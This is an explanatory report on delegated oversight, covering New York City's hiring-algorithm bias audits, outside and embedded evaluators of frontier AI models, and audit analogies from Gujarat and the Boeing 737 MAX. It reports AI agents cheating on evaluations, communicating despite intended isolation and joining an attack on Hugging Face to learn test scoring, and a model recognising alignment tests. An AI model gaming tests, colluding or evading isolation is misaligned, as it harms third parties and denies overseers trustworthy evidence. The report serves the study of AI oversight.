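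Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and enforcement relies mainly on complaints. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish an audit with terrible results and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require employers to send their audits to the department, which keeps no public collection of them.

### An impact ratio and what it hides

Every audit has to report impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, the impact ratio is the share of a group that the tool advances, divided by the share for the group that does best. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Of these, 400 say they are men, 400 say they are women and 200 don't say. The tool advances 200 of the men and 180 of the women:

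- Selection rate for men: 200/400 = 0.50
- Selection rate for women: 180/400 = 0.45
- Impact ratio for women: 0.45/0.50 = 0.90

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would pass this "four-fifths rule", but the rule is a rough guide, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it.

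But the calculation leaves out the 200 people who didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 180/600, or 0.30, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If they were all women and the tool advanced them all, women would have a higher rate than men. Neither extreme is likely, but the published ratio of 0.90 doesn't rule either out.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for real audits. The team, which includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits it could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants. Where the audits gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% on the milder assumption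 that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

The rules also let employers that use the same tool pool their data, which can hide even more. Suppose the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women at a large employer, but 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at a small one. The small employer's own ratio is 0.40, but it can publish the pooled ratio of about 0.95.

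For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this, because two groups can have similar shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would get a ratio close to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so an audit using that data would not evaluate the hiring tool.

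### Searching 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about any audits the search had missed.

A review of 391 employers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Some of the others had no vacancies in the city at the time, but only 14 of the 267 with vacancies had posted an audit.

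The rest did not necessarily break the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might have put the audit where a trained student couldn't find it in half an hour. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them only to applicants, and the students didn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may all have been right, but nobody could tell without knowing how much weight each employer gave its software. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

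The department can't infer a poor result when an employer publishes no audit, as a regulator can in the simplest models of disclosure, because exempt employers don't publish audits either. An employer with a poor result can pass as exempt by not publishing, and has good reason to do so because the fine may be smaller than the damages it risks. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a larger sum in a discrimination case.

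The published results fit the suspicion that employers withhold unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but people in the audit business told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

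Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks less favorable, since 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because the earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each and a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits.

### What the auditors could see

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Not every auditor they approached agreed to talk, so the sample may not be representative, but the interviews explain much about the quality of the audits.

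The main difficulty was getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the company that sold the software often holds the data, and the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get data. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Hiring an auditor therefore didn't close the information gap, because the auditor lacked the facts that the regulator also lacked and had no legal power to demand them from the vendor.

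The rules also left much to the auditor's judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules don't settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half male and half female.

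Auditors disagreed about what independence required. Some employers did early audits in-house and argued that a different department was independent enough. Many interviewees audited companies they already worked with, and several also sold advice, which two said paid better than auditing. One interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. That is plausible, but an auditor who hopes to sell a consulting contract also has a reason not to upset the client. Regulators in other industries have tried to change these incentives.

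Some of the auditors' mistakes could be seen in the audits themselves. The impact ratio compares each group with the one that does best, so it shouldn't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the best one. Each case may be harmless, but a regulator that was reading the audits could have resolved the disagreement with a paragraph of guidance.

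The law had some benefits. Several interviewees said it had led clients to document their AI systems or adopt wider safeguards, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Another interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports.

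The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the two firms that appeared most often as auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have a stake in how people see these audits, but their figures agree with DLA Piper's.

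Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential breaches, and one company may account for several. Even if half of them turned out not to be breaches, the department would have missed most of the problems in public documents.

The regulator took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so it learned which companies were publishing audits from groups with no formal role in the law. The sample contained only companies that had published something, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

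The complaints system worked badly too. When state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have had little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Applicants often can't tell whether software covered by the law has assessed them, and most of those who called to complain might not have got through.

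*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical skill. Some of the missing skill was available inside city government, because the department had arranged for the Office of Technology and Innovation to help, but it didn't consistently ask for that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. DLA Piper adds that the department also left its own formal enforcement workbook unused. Private auditors couldn't make up for the department's failure to use this help, because someone there still had to judge whether the audits were any good.

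The department agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It defended its reliance on complaints, citing limited resources. It refused to study why it received so few, to set up a way of finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the state auditors had found. These refusals probably matter more than the promises, since a better complaints system can't help applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain.

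Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed. The department was able to read company websites without waiting for a complaint, as it did with the 32. Finding out how much weight an employer gives its software is harder, and published documents may not reveal it.

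### Changes in 2026

The department has since got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more complex, data-driven investigations, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The changes at the department should help with the shortage of skill, but it isn't yet clear whether they have led to a case under Local Law 144.

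In a follow-up to a 2023 audit, the Comptroller found that the technology office the department promised to consult had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias in the city's own AI, Smart Cities Dive reported. The office's staff may still be able to read a bias audit, but they may not have much time for one.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. The law doesn't change what private employers have to audit or publish.

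Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, a kind of limit New York City's law lacks. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires employers to notify applicants and employees instead of commissioning audits. Employers there still have a reason to test their software, because Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination suits.

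## Outside testing of the most capable models

New York's bias auditors often could not get data from the companies that sold the hiring software. Outside testers of the most capable AI models have a worse version of this problem, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers, along with the records of how it was trained and how it behaved. Private evaluators, several of them non-profits, negotiate access with one company at a time. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models, but they too have mostly needed the companies' consent.

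### From the finished model to a desk in the office

METR, an American non-profit, has the longest record of any evaluator. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but later asked people not to describe this as auditing. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* calls the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect a release.

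The terms were only somewhat better in June 2026, when METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that this review was about confidentiality, and METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

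The evaluation also had trouble with its main measurement, the "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
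| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond others on software and research tasks, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Skilled testers with access to the finished model therefore relied partly on the company's own numbers.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported misbehaviour by the model, including through internal monitoring. Eleven days later OpenAI began the test runs that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. The delay counts against METR's reassurance, but not decisively, because METR had said that nobody could validate such monitoring without deep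 access to internal systems, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a different, unreleased model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. How much damage a model does inside the company also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending the model questions. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

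### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive this access. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

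Anthropic's reason for redaction is that some of the evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a good test of that bargain. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate.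 METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public information alone, but they can do little to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up rival developers. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

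Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. That is a lot to ask, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's worry about rivals is reasonable, but nearly anything informative about the speed of a company's research would interest its rivals. A regulator required to keep the material confidential could read it without revealing it to them.

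METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its argument did not support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but this effect is modest because the revision would change only a document, not a model or a safeguard.

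### OpenAI's four agreements

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

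| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
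| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

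The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious limit. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model during its pilot, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

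Under Apollo's rule about conversations, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But evaluators work inside a company's offices partly to hear such remarks, which outside testers never hear.

In return, both evaluators can describe their own limits. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Readers can therefore learn that OpenAI is withholding something, but this is weak evidence of bad news, since a company hiding only trade secrets would also refuse some requests.

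Apollo has already used its right to complain. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. The public learned of the limits less than three weeks after the announcement, which is much better than finding out from a vague final report, but complaining doesn't get Apollo the missing access.

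Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since OpenAI didn't have to sign them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Both views may be right, because the accord seems to commit OpenAI to less than Altman promised.

### Who pays, and other ties

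METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from companies for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. Both groups avoid the arrangement in New York, where the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

But an evaluator that needs no money from a company still depends on it for future access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It said it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate the next incident, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would admit to being influenced in this way, and METR's admission is better evidence of the pressure than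 an outsider's suspicion would be.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

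Revocable access is the hardest of these objections to answer. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could protest publicly but could not keep its access. The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic is somewhat weaker, since METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's view of its own threshold and disclosed how much the company redacted. Holding assessors to an accountant's standard of independence would also exclude many of the people who understand these models best. OpenAI's rules for its assessors are a compromise, with cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

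Goodfire has a more ordinary conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful to anyone who wants an independent opinion of OpenAI.

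### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Such records can show what an intruder did, but OpenAI held the transcripts containing the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI invited METR to look at them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The work went as follows:

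1. From 29 to 31 July they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.
2. On 5 and 6 August they returned to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments.
3. On 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, after their second draft had pointed out gaps.
4. On 26 August METR published its report. OpenAI published its own on the same day, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes. METR had not seen it beforehand.

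METR published an independent account about six weeks after the attack. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, whereas The Decoder had described their goal as stealing test solutions.

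METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit. If it had stopped after the two days originally planned, it would have seen about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually reviewed. OpenAI cooperated throughout, but its first selection was far from complete, which suggests that a single information request from a regulator would often miss a lot.

METR could ask OpenAI for data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. It also couldn't query the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says that all important redactions were mentioned. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and its comments led to changes in emphasis and tone.

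The length of the transcripts also weakened the investigation. METR could not read everything by hand in the time available, so it gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found mistakes in the agents' work, expects that it missed others, and cannot rule out that the agents misled it. An official investigator would have faced much the same choice.

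### The British and American institutes

Governments can also employ their own testers. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which had about 250 staff by autumn 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It started with much less money, up to $10 million from Congress in March 2024.

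The British institute has no regulatory role. CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. An institute in that position can report a flaw to the developer and ask for a fix.

Developers have sometimes fixed the problems that outside testers found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025),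 says that one UK AISI finding led it to restructure a safeguard.

These are the clearest cases in which outside testing changed a product, clearer than anything the embedded evaluators have reported so far. The accounts come from the companies, which had much more reason to publicise flaws they had fixed than advice they had rejected. The flaws were also ones that nobody wants in a product. A finding that a model should not be released at all would be a much harder test of the relationship between a company and its outside testers.

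The quality of government testing is in dispute. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, from April 2026, describes it as broken. Larger budgets cannot solve every problem, because models may recognise tests, which limits what any tester can conclude. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognise tests, considering in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AI Security Institute 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

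### Skill without a right of access

Outside testers need little more than technical skill to test models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI did not need the developer's permission to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American industry, so it had an interest in that comparison, but other researchers can download the same model and repeat the test.

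Closed models are harder for outsiders to examine, especially before release. Companies that let government testers in get skilled help and some public credit. Those incentives are strongest for a product that is about to go on sale and weakest for an internal model with embarrassing behaviour, like the research model in the Hugging Face attack. Even a large staff of excellent testers could not have examined that model, or known to ask about it, unless OpenAI had decided to show it to them.

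The EU's AI Office has nearly the opposite problem, with a right of access but a small safety unit. METR gives the office technical assistance and is also a partner of the British institute, so the two already share some expertise. More directly, the AI Office could use its legal powers to get access and bring in outside evaluators to do the testing. That would probably help more than giving the office more power or the evaluators more expertise, provided the evaluators could show the office their full findings.

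A legal right of access does not fully solve the problem either. METR needed three visits and conversations with nine researchers to understand how OpenAI's data had been put together, and a company can comply with a legal demand while giving much less help. OpenAI had an interest in explaining itself to investigators it had invited, but it might have sent a regulator the same 285 transcripts through its lawyers. Still, a regulator with legal powers can keep asking questions after the company wants to stop, which METR could not do.

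### Whether findings reach anyone who can act

Most embedded evaluators report to the company and to the public. The only oversight body named in Transluce's agreement is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the organisation it oversees. The committee can still be useful, because a director who reads an unredacted report can ask managers questions that the public would not know to ask.

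Public authorities usually have to work from what evaluators publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic may be useful to them despite its redactions, because its table of withheld evidence lists material they could request. The AI Office could demand some of that material from Anthropic, if its powers allowed, without METR breaking any promise. No such request has been reported.

California took the more forceful step of suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. The suit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. METR's report can help establish what the agents did, but METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent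 of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. The most thorough outside account of the incident therefore provides little evidence about whether the safeguards were adequate, which is the question the case depends on.

That was a defensible way to divide the work. Three people could not have examined everything in six days, and OpenAI would presumably have been less open with investigators who were assessing its legal liability. In a lawsuit, California can seek court orders for documents and sworn testimony, but that will take much longer, and OpenAI's employees will probably be more guarded than they were with METR.

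California's legislature has also passed a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. International commitments remain weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

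The phrase "where appropriate" is sensible, since a small model that sorts invoices doesn't need a team of evaluators on site. The EU's code of practice also makes outside evaluation conditional, but the AI Office can ask a company to justify its reading of the condition. If the Paris Call leaves that judgment to the signatories, a company could skip outside testing for an internal research model and still say it had kept its promise. The promised alerts could add more to what governments know, because OpenAI took at least a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own models, and an early report from the victim might have shortened the delay.

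## Delegated oversight in other industries

Most arrangements for overseeing AI are too new for anyone to have measured their results. Other industries have delegated the same kinds of work for decades, and economists tested one such arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat with a randomised experiment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up a system of private environmental audits because the state pollution board was not enforcing pollution limits through its own inspections. Every factory with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm each year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the board.

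The rules looked strict. Auditors needed degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. If a plant submitted no audit, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the board, the auditors and the plants all thought the system produced unreliable information. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board barely looked at the reports, and industry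 went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

The researchers worked with the board to change the system for some plants and not others. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that appeared to need an audit from a private firm. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

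1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

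Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that were still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### What the auditors had been reporting

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

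| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, by repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than checkers found compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The checkers' repeat readings didn't cluster under the limit, which largely rules out innocent explanations for the clustering in the original readings, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply.

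The new rules eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working in both groups at once reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. Higher pay alone doesn't explain much of the change either. Auditors under the new rules got about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but the researchers estimated that taking real readings cost about 26,000 more than inventing them, so an auditor who switched would have earned slightly less than before.

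The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There is some weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at these plants fell during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that some auditors had still been understating pollution. The researchers think the parts depend on each other. For example, a flat fee without repeat checks would still allow bribes.

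### Whether the plants got cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Those results are consistent because almost all of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect little to happen if an auditor reported it honestly.

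The finding on pollution is less certain than the finding on honesty. It depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings, and the estimated effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped those readings. They argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations. They also estimate, tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and checkers who stayed in the job longer might start colluding with auditors.

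Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform did not significantly change that share. Some of those plants were exempt or had closed, but there are signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. New York City has the same problem with employers that publish no bias audit.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it, delegates more than measurement. It lets some of a manufacturer's own employees do certification work on its behalf. This is attractive because nobody knows a new aircraft better than the engineers who designed it. At Boeing these employees were known as authorized representatives. They depended on Boeing for their salary, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plant for their next contract.

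The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Each plane had two of these sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

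The official inquiry that covered delegation in the most detail was by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It blamed the aircraft's crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

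Boeing already had much of the information the FAA lacked. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers about the delay, and the committee found that no rule required it to, according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee also documented several times when authorized representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not take them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough.

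Delegation had put someone with the right skills in the right place, and that person had noticed a problem, but the regulator didn't learn of it. Nearly the opposite happened in New York, where independent auditors often couldn't get the data.

The committee calls the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". That may be fair, but information capture describes the MCAS part more exactly, because even an FAA official with no sympathy for Boeing would not have known about the simulator test. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. This is a weak defence, because it means a manufacturer could follow the rules and still leave the regulator ignorant of something so important. The committee drew much the same conclusion.

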